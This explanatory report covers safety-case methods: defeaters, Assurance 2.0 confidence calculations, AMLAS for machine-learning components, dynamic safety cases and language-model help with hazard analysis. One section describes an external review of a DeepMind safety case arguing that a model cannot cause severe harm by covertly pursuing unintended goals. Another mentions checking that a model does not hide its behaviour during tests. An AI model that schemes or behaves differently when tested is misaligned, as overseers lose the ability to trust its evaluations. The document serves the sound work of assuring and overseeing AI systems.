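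The author of a safety case can answer a defeater, and GSN diagrams can record both the defeater and the answer. If the developer repeats the analysis without the 600 training records and the tool still catches 135 of the remaining 140 urgent patients, the undermining defeater is itself defeated and the evidence supports the claim again. If the developer has no answer about the touchscreen, experts must judge how much of the argument is affected. The tool may well catch most urgent patients, but the case no longer gives a good reason to believe that it does.

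Because a safety case is rarely a proof, reviewers can always invent another undercutting defeater. The working group advises them to use judgement about which ones to pursue.

### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

In *eliminative argumentation*, the author builds the whole case around defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be wrong. The author tries to eliminate each one rather than collect support for the claim. The answer to a defeater is itself a claim, so it can have defeaters of its own. A branch of the argument can end when no doubt about it remains. For example, an author can mark a reasoning step "Is OK" when its premise and conclusion are logically equivalent.

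Goodenough and colleagues, who worked on an early form of the method, proposed a simple score for confidence in an argument. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), they write it as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number the author has resolved. If the triage developer has resolved the defeaters about the incident report and the training records but not the one about the touchscreen, confidence is 2|3.

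A score of 2|3 means that reviewers have removed two of the three doubts, or defeaters, they identified. It is not a probability of two-thirds, because the method assumes that confidence rises with each doubt removed but does not define by how much. The score also counts a trivial doubt the same as a fatal one. If a diligent reviewer finds five more defeaters, the score becomes 2|8, even though the tool is no more dangerous than before, while a reviewer who stops after removing two easy ones can report 2|2. The list of defeaters is therefore much more useful than the score.

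### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence but sets a stricter standard for the finished case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the goal "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could overturn the conclusion. They assess this confidence from four angles: the logic, the probabilities, the challenges and the remaining risks.

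Reviewers check the logic first. Where possible, each step should be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. Any condition that this depends on goes into a side-claim, which then needs its own support. In the triage case, the step from the trial to the emergency department would need the side-claim that patients' entries are as accurate as nurses' entries.

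Evidence enters the argument in two stages. A *measured claim* states what the evidence is: the tool caught 194 of 200 urgent patients in the trial. A *useful claim* states what it means: the tool will catch at least 95% of urgent patients in this hospital. The reviewer then compares how likely the evidence would be if the useful claim were true and if it were false. One way to measure this is

log [P(evidence | claim is true) ÷ P(evidence | claim is false)].

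*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates the idea with invented figures for software testing. In the example, correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.1% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the software is correct. The main weakness is the standard testers use to decide whether a result is right. If the engineers make sure before testing that the specification is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13.3% of the time, and a pass is over seven times as likely if the software is correct.

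The author must then answer every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Small doubts can add up. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis program might be tolerable, while a hundred might not. Reviewers can also write a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the system is not safe.

Under these rules, a case with even one uninvestigated defeater is incomplete. Investigating every defeater could delay a project for a long time, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to rank defeaters and address the most significant first. The ranking also covers threats discovered after the system is in use.

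As with a hazard log, nobody can be sure that the list of defeaters is complete.

### Defeater Cards

A list of defeaters is hard to use later if nobody recorded where they came from or why the team dismissed some of them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form with one card for each defeater. They surveyed 46 papers, drew out 16 things worth documenting, and arranged them under six questions. Part of a card for the touchscreen problem might read:

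| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The trial used nurses' entries, so its result may not apply to patients' entries |
| Why? | Patients may leave out important symptoms and wait too long |
| Who? | An emergency nurse and a statistician raised the problem |
| When? | Before launch; it arises whenever a patient checks in alone |
| Where? | The symptom screen at the entrance |
| How? | Nurses will enter the symptoms until a new trial is finished; mistakes by nurses remain possible |

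The card also has a version number, a date and a status, such as open or mitigated. The "who" entry covers software as well as people, because some teams now ask language models to suggest defeaters.

One of the two worked examples by Gohar and colleagues concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The safety case assumed that combining radar, radio signals and a camera would make the drone better at detecting other aircraft. But when the sensors disagreed, the drone could switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too near the sun. The card lists radar clutter as another cause of disagreement, so a reviewer can see that the remedy deals with only part of the problem.

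Gohar and colleagues complain that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". The six questions should make such vague defeaters harder to write. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in cards for minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. They have published 12 further cards but have not yet run user studies, so it is unclear whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

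### Ten claims at 95%

Some reviewers also want an estimate of how likely the safety case is to be right, because the risk can be much higher if it is wrong. Suppose the triage case puts the risk of serious harm at 1 in 100,000 patients, the reviewers are 95% confident that the case is right, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were wrong. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 1 in 17,000, which is about six times the figure in the case.

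It is hard to be 95% confident in a large argument. Suppose that a safety case depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and that the reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So the reviewers should be about 60% confident in the conclusion. To be 95% confident in it, they would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim.

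Claims in a safety case are rarely independent. The same inexperienced team may have run several of the tests, for instance. A second calculation works whatever the dependence. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of those chances:

confidence ≥ 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50.

To see why, imagine 100 equally likely situations, with each of the ten claims false in five of them. In the worst case, no two claims are false in the same situation, so 50 situations contain a false claim and confidence that all ten claims are true is 50%. In the best case, all ten are false in the same five situations, and confidence is 95%. With 20 claims, the minimum confidence falls to zero.

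Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but no longer do so for general use. The results are always low for a large argument, and they hardly depend on what the argument says. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the claims relate to one another. This table shows what happens to three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
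|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 3 | 85% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same conclusion | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

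In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the reviewers' confidence in the later claims if the earlier ones hold.

The answer ranges from 55% to 99.7%, depending on which row the reviewer chooses. The last row is the most tempting and the easiest to misuse. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, reviewers are 95% confident in software because of testing and 90% confident because of an independent analysis of the code. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. But if the reviewers are only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, the result drops to 89.5%. The triage tool and the nurse might look like two such checks, but a nurse who sees the tool's "can wait" first may rely on it.

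In the averaging row, ten equally weighted hazards with 95% confidence in each would give 95%, not the 60% that comes from multiplying the confidences. Averaging makes sense if the hazards are alternatives and the question is whether the system can handle whichever one arises. The average is not the probability that all ten claims are true, which can never exceed confidence in the weakest claim.

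### Criticism of the numbers, and the replies

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence and built small examples in which the methods gave implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these examples and reply to them.

One objection is that many strong claims can hide a very weak one. If reviewers rate 19 claims at 95% and one at 5%, the average is 90.5%, even though the argument may depend on the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is a problem for methods that use numbers to decide whether an argument is sound. In their method, reviewers judge the logic first. They would reject a claim at 5% and calculate nothing until the author had fixed it.

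This works for an obviously bad claim. It is less reassuring for a claim at 70%, which a reviewer might accept as true. If 19 other claims are at 95%, the average is still almost 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the numbers can help people notice such weaker claims, but this requires reviewers to look at the individual figures and not just the one at the top.

Graydon and Holloway also show that how an author divides up the argument can change the resulting confidence figure. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger claim with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because dividing one set of tests into ten should leave less confidence in each part. A careful assessor would lower the figures, but the formula does not require this.

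In another example, cutting confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4% under one of the 12 methods. That drop is absurdly small for an argument that depends on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the list, so their result would fall from 89.9% to 0.009%. Their reply is convincing on this example.

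Numerical estimates can also give a false sense of precision. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously concerned about how the seals would behave in the cold. Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both cases and treat numbers as a supplement to logic and challenge. Their own figures are subjective estimates, so they seem most useful for comparing parts of an argument and trying out different assumptions.

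Reviewers can also ask for a written explanation of how confident they should be in the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends a separate *confidence argument*, which explains why people should believe the important steps, what remains uncertain and why that is tolerable. The safety case's author can deal with an uncertainty by changing the design, restricting the use, adding an independent line of argument or gathering more evidence. For the touchscreen, the hospital could restrict the use by having nurses enter the symptoms, or gather more evidence through a new trial. Either would probably help patients more than a better estimate of the uncertainty.

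### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review that used Assurance 2.0. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They read it separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink, then searched each part of the argument for defeaters (reasons it might fail) and wrote three counter-cases.

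They found several kinds of gap:

- **Unclear purpose.** The reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed a decision to deploy the model or was a piece of research.
- **A vague top claim.** The case did not define "severe harm".
- **Weak evidence.** The test results gave moderate support to narrow claims about the test tasks, but only weak support to the broader claims about deployment.
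- **Untested reliance on human oversight.** The case did not specify the oversight in enough detail or show that it would work.

Two of the reviewers also tried the Assurance 2.0 method of weighing evidence. They found it valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. The team reported its judgements in words rather than as probabilities, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. It did not try to assess overall confidence while defeaters remained unresolved.

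Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than its authors intended. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review was not an independent test of that method. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to one company.

The review took about four person-months, partly because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and had to work out missing material themselves, such as how the model could cause harm. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for that material before continuing.

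## How is a safety case built for a system that contains machine learning, and kept true as it changes?

Machine learning software gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. A car's stop-sign detector, for instance, learns from thousands of labelled photographs. Nobody can read its code to find out whether it will recognise the next sign, so the safety case has to be based on what the developers required, the data they chose and the tests they ran.

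*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, for building this argument in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The stages run alongside the software's development, and the team can return to an earlier one after a bad test result. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN argument template, and the completed arguments form the safety case for the component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process yields 34 items of safety evidence.

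AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. Its argument includes an explicit assumption that the safety requirements the wider system places on the component are correct. The safety case for the wider system has to justify those requirements.

### One hazard, from the road to the test results

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector with illustrative figures. The hazard is that the car drives into a junction without stopping because the detector misses the sign.

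In the scoping stage, the engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. The camera sends a stream of still frames, so the detector gets many chances to see each sign, but it must see the sign early enough for the car to brake comfortably. They work out from this that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A second requirement limits false detections to under 1% of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. A third is that the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

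The requirements stage turns these into something engineers can measure on the model itself. The detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The score must be at least 0.90, even in rain, fog, glare or poor light, or when the sign is damaged or partly hidden.

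The data stage sets requirements for four properties:

- **Relevance:** The photographs should match the place of use. A team that has German photographs for a British car must remove the signs that do not appear on British roads.
- **Completeness:** The data should cover every realistic combination of conditions. The example lists six conditions with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The team finds too few photographs with heavy rain and adds artificial ones.
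- **Accuracy:** The labels should be right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements, instead of taking a majority vote.
- **Balance:** The data should include enough of each important group. A DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were male.

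In the learning stage, the team trains many candidate models and logs the reason for each choice. If several candidates meet the requirements, the team picks the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false alarms.

Verification then uses photographs that the developers have never seen, including deliberately hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. A mathematical tool can also calculate how much fog the model tolerates. In the illustration, the score falls below 0.90 once fog passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is acceptable if fog on the car's normal routes stays below that level. The proof applies only to fogged versions of the photographs in the verification set.

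Finally, in the deployment stage, the team checks that the model still works in the car. The car's small computer needs a version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely. This may make the model less accurate, so the team repeats the tests on that computer.

| Level | What the safety case contains |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car enters a junction because the detector missed a stop sign |
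| Requirement on the detector | Find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| Requirement on the model | Score at least 0.90 in all the listed conditions |
| Requirement on the data | Include every realistic combination of conditions |
| Evidence | Data checks, tests on unseen photographs, fog analysis, tests on the car's computer |

A reviewer can read the table from the bottom up and check whether each row justifies the one above. Here the model's requirement does not justify the detector's. A model that finds 90% of stop signs, with perfect boxes and no false alarms, would score 0.90. It would meet the model's requirement but fail the detector's 95% requirement, from which the model's was derived. AMLAS calls for the team to justify the threshold at this step, and in a real case the reviewer would send this threshold back.

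A branch that hides a sign in one frame probably hides it in the next nine too, so a detector that finds the sign in 95% of frames may still miss it ten times in a row, which would almost never happen if misses were independent. The safety case therefore needs evidence about whole approaches to a junction as well as single frames.

Teams have applied AMLAS to pedestrian detection, a satellite that reports wildfires and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that the method is usable, but they do not measure whether it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise safety metrics, justify the choice of data and keep the evidence valid in service.

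### What a run of successful tests can support

Suppose that a system fails once in every 1,000 uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If the triage tool in the previous section had caught all 200 urgent patients in its trial, the result would have supported a miss rate below 1.5%. If the test allows one failure, the team needs about 4,700 trials to support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

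The trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames from a drive past ten stop signs are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

Evidence of reliability also has to reflect real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its estimates on the *operational profile*, a description of how people will use the software. For example, a medical tool might fail on 1 in 10,000 adults and 1 in 100 children. It would then fail on about 1 in 5,000 patients in a hospital where 1% of patients are children, and about 1 in 480 where 20% are.

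Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how to include such doubts in the calculation. They want 99.99% confidence that their stop-sign detector misses a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. If they test it on 100,000 perfectly labelled photographs of stop signs on German roads, it must miss fewer than 149. The table shows how the failure rate that testing must demonstrate changes as they add further factors, with each row including the factors above it.

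| Factor | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested conditions | 0.15% |
| The software flags at least 30% of its own failures | 0.21% |
| A location check catches about half of the out-of-scope uses | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Where nobody has data, the calculation assumes that every out-of-scope use fails and every wrong label hides a failure. The result improves when a team adds safeguards and worsens when labels are sloppy, whereas a test score alone doesn't account for either. Kläs and colleagues exclude software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs in general from the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions, but they still recommend it as a last line of defence.

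### Why general-purpose models are harder

AMLAS suits a stop-sign detector because the detector performs a single task. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with models of this kind, rather than large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' records for doctors can describe its own use, but it did not choose the training data and probably cannot inspect it.

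Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* which premises of a traditional safety case fail for such models. These models have no full specification, because developers train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover their abilities afterwards. They also have no fixed task, and their behaviour depends on the instructions, documents and tools each user gives them. The owner of the finished system may not control the model, since the supplier can change it without notice.

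There is often also no answer key, or *ground truth*, because two doctors may write different but equally good summaries of one record. Evaluators then argue instead that the AI is no worse than current practice. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have formally certified current practice.

Comparing error rates can also mislead. Suppose that AI summaries leave out a drug allergy in 2 records per 1,000, and doctors' own summaries in 3 per 1,000. Even if a larger trial confirmed the difference, the AI summaries could still be more dangerous, because a doctor who wrote the summary may remember the missing allergy, while one who only read the AI's version would not know about it.

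### Two frameworks for the wider argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) respond by placing the argument about the model inside a larger one. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument lets a reader trace an ethical claim down to the technical evidence for it. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards and matching the effort to the risk.

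The BIG argument has four linked parts:

1. The **ethics argument** covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. It would reject a system that exposed one group to danger and gave it nothing in return.
2. The **system safety argument** covers the hazards of the whole system, including its users and backups.
3. The **purpose-specific model argument** follows AMLAS for a model with a defined job.
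4. The **general-purpose model argument** covers the abilities and safeguards of an underlying model such as a chatbot.

Habli and colleagues show why the second part matters with an example from intensive care. Under hospital procedure, nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, a nurse may have to give it on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the paperwork later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment, even if its model never made a mistake. Tests of the model alone would not reveal this hazard.

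The BIG argument is weakest in the parts that matter most for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues say that arguments about these models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny. There are also few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. Their examples, which include a robot that helps people dress and a wildfire satellite, come from separate projects, so no complete BIG case for a single system is available yet. Habli and colleagues call for such case studies.

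Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted what they found into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. They provide templates for assembling these into a safety case, and four ready-made patterns for particular problems of AI: abilities discovered only during evaluation, risk comparisons without ground truth, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a threshold. Earlier templates were narrower. Those by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), for example, cover autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles, with sections on safety requirements, hazard analysis and a safety monitor.

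Lee and colleagues tried their framework on a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders, which are companies' bids for public contracts. The trial shows that the framework's parts fit together on a real system, but it is less informative about physical safety because a bad tender decision rarely injures anyone. A template can also make a weak case look complete, so reviewers still need to test each argument for defeaters.

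### A safe model or a safe use?

People who write safety cases for AI disagree about what the top claim should be. Some want to show that the model is safe, whatever anyone builds with it. Habli and colleagues describe one such proposal, by Clymer and colleagues, in which the developer argues that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the model could cause one, the developer argues instead that outside controls prevent it from doing so, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser oversees it.

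This approach makes sense because some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are worrying in almost any setting, and developers have the best chance of noticing them before other companies build products on the model.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider it intractable to align models that nobody understands, that is, to make them reliably do what people intend. They want engineers to show instead that each *use* of AI is safe, by treating the model as an untrusted part and surrounding it with checks. In their view, everything a language model writes is a "hallucination", and training merely suppresses the harmful and useless ones. The suppression is imperfect because there are huge numbers of defects, each rare.

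Arithmetic supports them on this point. If a model has 1,000 different defects, each of which causes a failure once in a million uses, together they cause one failure per 1,000 uses. A test with 3,000 trials would reveal about three of the defects, and about 997 would remain after the developers fixed those.

When engineers know how a system will be used, they can list the hazards, calculate how reliable each part must be, and add a guard that checks the AI's output. For a program that recommends drug doses, the guard could be a few lines of ordinary software that block any dose above a safe maximum.

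Many outputs are too complicated for such a simple guard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking a language model will probably require more AI, which should differ in design from the model and be demonstrably more reliable. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses and an AI guard misses 1% of errors. If the guard is equally likely to miss every kind of error, one dangerous error gets through in 100,000 uses. But if the two share a blind spot that accounts for half of the model's errors, one gets through in about 2,000 uses. A safety case therefore still needs evidence about how the models behave.

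The dispute depends largely on whether the AI has a known purpose. A hospital that wants AI to summarise patients' records can list the hazards, but the developer of a public chatbot cannot list every use, and the chatbot may cause harm by doing exactly what a user asked. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this danger, but their remedies, such as making society more resilient, are much less specific than their advice on guards. They also wrote in 2025 that real machine intelligence was a long way off. AI has advanced quickly since then, which weakens their case for giving extreme risks less attention.

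Habli and colleagues take a middle position, in which developers should first establish with high confidence that a model does not, for example, hide its behaviour during tests. People should then judge safety once they know where and how the model will be used. This order makes sense for AI that advises engineers, doctors or emergency managers, where evidence about the model supports the safety case but the main claim is about a specific use in a specific place.

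### When the model or the world changes

A safety case describes a system at one moment. Afterwards, a road authority may redesign its stop signs, a hospital may start treating different patients, or a supplier may replace the model.

Engineers can use the calculation by Kläs and colleagues to estimate when a safety case will expire. It treats the share of out-of-scope uses as growing over time, as signs and streets change. In their example, the share is 0.05% and the target for all failures is 0.2%. If the share reached 0.2% and the car could not detect those uses, they would account for every failure the target allows, and no test result could support the claim any longer. If engineers can estimate how fast conditions change, they can work out when to renew the evidence.

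A new model is a more abrupt change, because thirty thousand successful trials on last month's model do not by themselves show that the new one is safe. The team has to repeat the trials or explain why the update could not matter, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the owner may not know that the evidence is out of date. A buyer can reduce this problem by insisting on a fixed version and advance warning of changes.

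For gradual changes, engineers can turn the assumptions in the safety case into measurements. Lee and colleagues describe how Cârlan and colleagues do this with *safety performance indicators*, live figures that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. A safety case that people update from such figures is called a *dynamic safety case*. For the stop-sign detector, the indicators might be:

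| Assumption | Indicator | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fog stays within the level that the model tolerates | Fog level on the road ahead | The car slows down and asks the driver to take over |
| The car stays in the country where the team tested it | GPS position | The driver takes over |
| Stop signs keep their design | Notices from the road authority | The team collects new photographs and tests again |
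| The detector misses few signs | Signs on the map that the detector did not report | Engineers investigate |

Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, in which the system monitors its own performance and can respond immediately, from offline monitoring, in which people look for wider changes that could make the safety requirements unsuitable. The fog and GPS checks are examples of online monitoring, while the notices from the road authority are part of offline monitoring.

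The last row shows a common difficulty in checking software on the road, where, as Habli and colleagues note, the right answers aren't available. A map can be used instead, but it may be out of date, or a new sign may be missing from both the map and the detector's output. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument for trusting an indicator like this.

### Letting software decide

Companies may update AI software weekly or even daily, much faster than a committee can review a safety case. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes automating much of the work. Each piece of evidence becomes a small machine-readable record of the property measured, the method, the conditions and the result, with a digital fingerprint of the exact model or data set. Rules combine these records into a "living" safety case. A result outside a preset limit automatically blocks the release.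 When one part changes, only the parts that depend on it need rechecking.

Zhao illustrates the idea with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%, and the company adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software does not test the new collection. It calculates a weighted average:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92.

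Later, while the chatbot is in use, an automatic fact checker samples 1,000 answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The system alerts an engineer because the rate is above the 3% limit, and automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot because the rate is also above 4%.

This is much faster than a manual review, and it leaves a record of why the software acted. But the example has several weaknesses:

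- **The average ignores what people ask.** If half of the questions concern the new documents, the accuracy that users experience is 87.5%, not 92%. This is the problem of the operational profile again.
- **The fact checker makes mistakes.** Such checkers can reject many correct statements, so a measured error rate of 5% may say more about the checker than about the chatbot.
- **Rare failures slip through.** A dangerous error that affects 1 answer in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a sample of 1,000.
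- **The automatic response may not help.** Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had moved on to topics that the documents covered poorly. The previous version may cover them no better.

Zhao acknowledges that the method works best for quantifiable evidence. For the rest, he suggests that the software wait for an expert's signed approval. That would bring back some of the delay, but only for decisions that need judgement.

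No automatic rule can check for a hazard that is missing from the safety case. Paterson and colleagues describe an example from an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, people noticed that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous yet mark too little of the diseased tissue on the map it produced. The designers had not foreseen this, and an indicator that counted correct classifications would have recorded a success. The team therefore returned to the first stage of AMLAS to reconsider the hazard analysis.

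## What happens when AI does part of the safety engineer's work?

Engineers can use a language model to find hazards, draft the safety case and review it. They have good reason to want the help. A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents, as Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*. Some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%, according to Siddique.

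The three tasks carry different risks. An engineer can reword a clumsy paragraph in a draft, but if nobody lists a hazard, nobody will design a safeguard for it, test for it or address it in the argument.

### Finding hazards

Two common methods give an AI something definite to fill in. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, reverse flow and so on. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), engineers go through the commands in a system and ask when it would be dangerous to give each one, withhold it or give it at the wrong moment. They call these dangerous cases *unsafe control actions*. At the Mill Lane level crossing, raising the barriers while a train is still passing is an unsafe control action.

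Siddique collects several early results. In 2023, Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of language-model responses on hazard analysis. In 2024, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA needed an expert's correction. In 2025, Qi and colleagues tested whether four leading models could carry out a HAZOP without human help, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. The same year, Collier and colleagues found that models were adequate at suggesting hazards but had difficulty quantifying the risks.

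These figures do not form a trend, because "contains useful information" is a much easier standard to meet than "is a valid scenario". They also describe old technology. ChatGPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so its error rate is now mainly of historical interest.

All three percentages measure the quality of what the AI wrote, not how many hazards it missed, and newer models would not remove this limit either. Suppose an AI lists 40 hazards for a crossing and the engineers reject 20 as wrong. Half of the entries are wrong however many hazards the crossing has. The remaining 20 are a very good start if it has 22 hazards in all, but if it has 60, the AI has missed two thirds of them.

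An AI's average score can also hide weaknesses. *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis, found that results varied considerably between hazard categories. A team that relies on the average could therefore get poor results in the category that matters most for its product.

Studies of other professional work offer some indirect evidence about the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and to rely on their first attempts. Epoch's staff do not analyse hazards, so this result applies only loosely to safety engineering, but those two habits would be particularly unhelpful in a search for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

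### How an AI's list can narrow the search

An engineer who reads an AI's list first may search less widely than one who starts without it. Siddique calls this narrowing the *competence shadow*. It is closely related to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to search less for what it missed.

Which hazards an AI-assisted analysis misses depends on what the AI is bad at. Siddique divides a safety engineer's competence into five parts: knowledge of the technology, knowledge of safety standards, experience of how systems fail in service, understanding of the setting, and judgement about risk. He thinks language models are good with standards and documents, but doubts that more documents would give them the experience, the understanding of the setting or the judgement, because engineers acquire these by making predictions and finding out which were wrong.

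He describes four mechanisms and gives each a number, roughly the share of the engineer's ability that remains after it takes effect. The examples here concern a robot that helps elderly people at home.

| Mechanism | What happens | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI lists mechanical failures and collisions, so the engineer thinks of more of those and overlooks how someone with dementia might react to the robot | 0.8 |
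| Attention | The engineer spends most of the review checking the AI's entries, because that job has a clear end and a search for missing ones does not | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer finds a hazard that the AI left out, doubts it and drops it | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers see the AI finish in minutes and cut the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four numbers, because each mechanism acts on whatever ability the others have left:

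0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10.

The engineer keeps about a tenth of the usual ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique then supposes that the engineer alone would find 85% of all hazards and the AI alone 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, together they find

0.65 + (1 − 0.65) × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

Of 100 hazards, the AI lists 65 and leaves out 35. The engineer would have found 85 of the 100 alone, but finds only 3 of the 35 when reviewing the AI's list, so the final list has 68. With no shadow, the engineer would have found about 30 of the 35, for a total of 95. Applied in the table's order, framing lowers that total to 89, attention to 72, confidence to 70 and time to 68, so most of the loss comes from how the engineer spends the review.

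Siddique chose values for all these parameters that seemed plausible given research on automation bias, and he states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 68% figure therefore illustrates a possible outcome and is not evidence that it occurs. He calls for controlled studies in which engineers analyse hazards with and without seeing the AI's work first.

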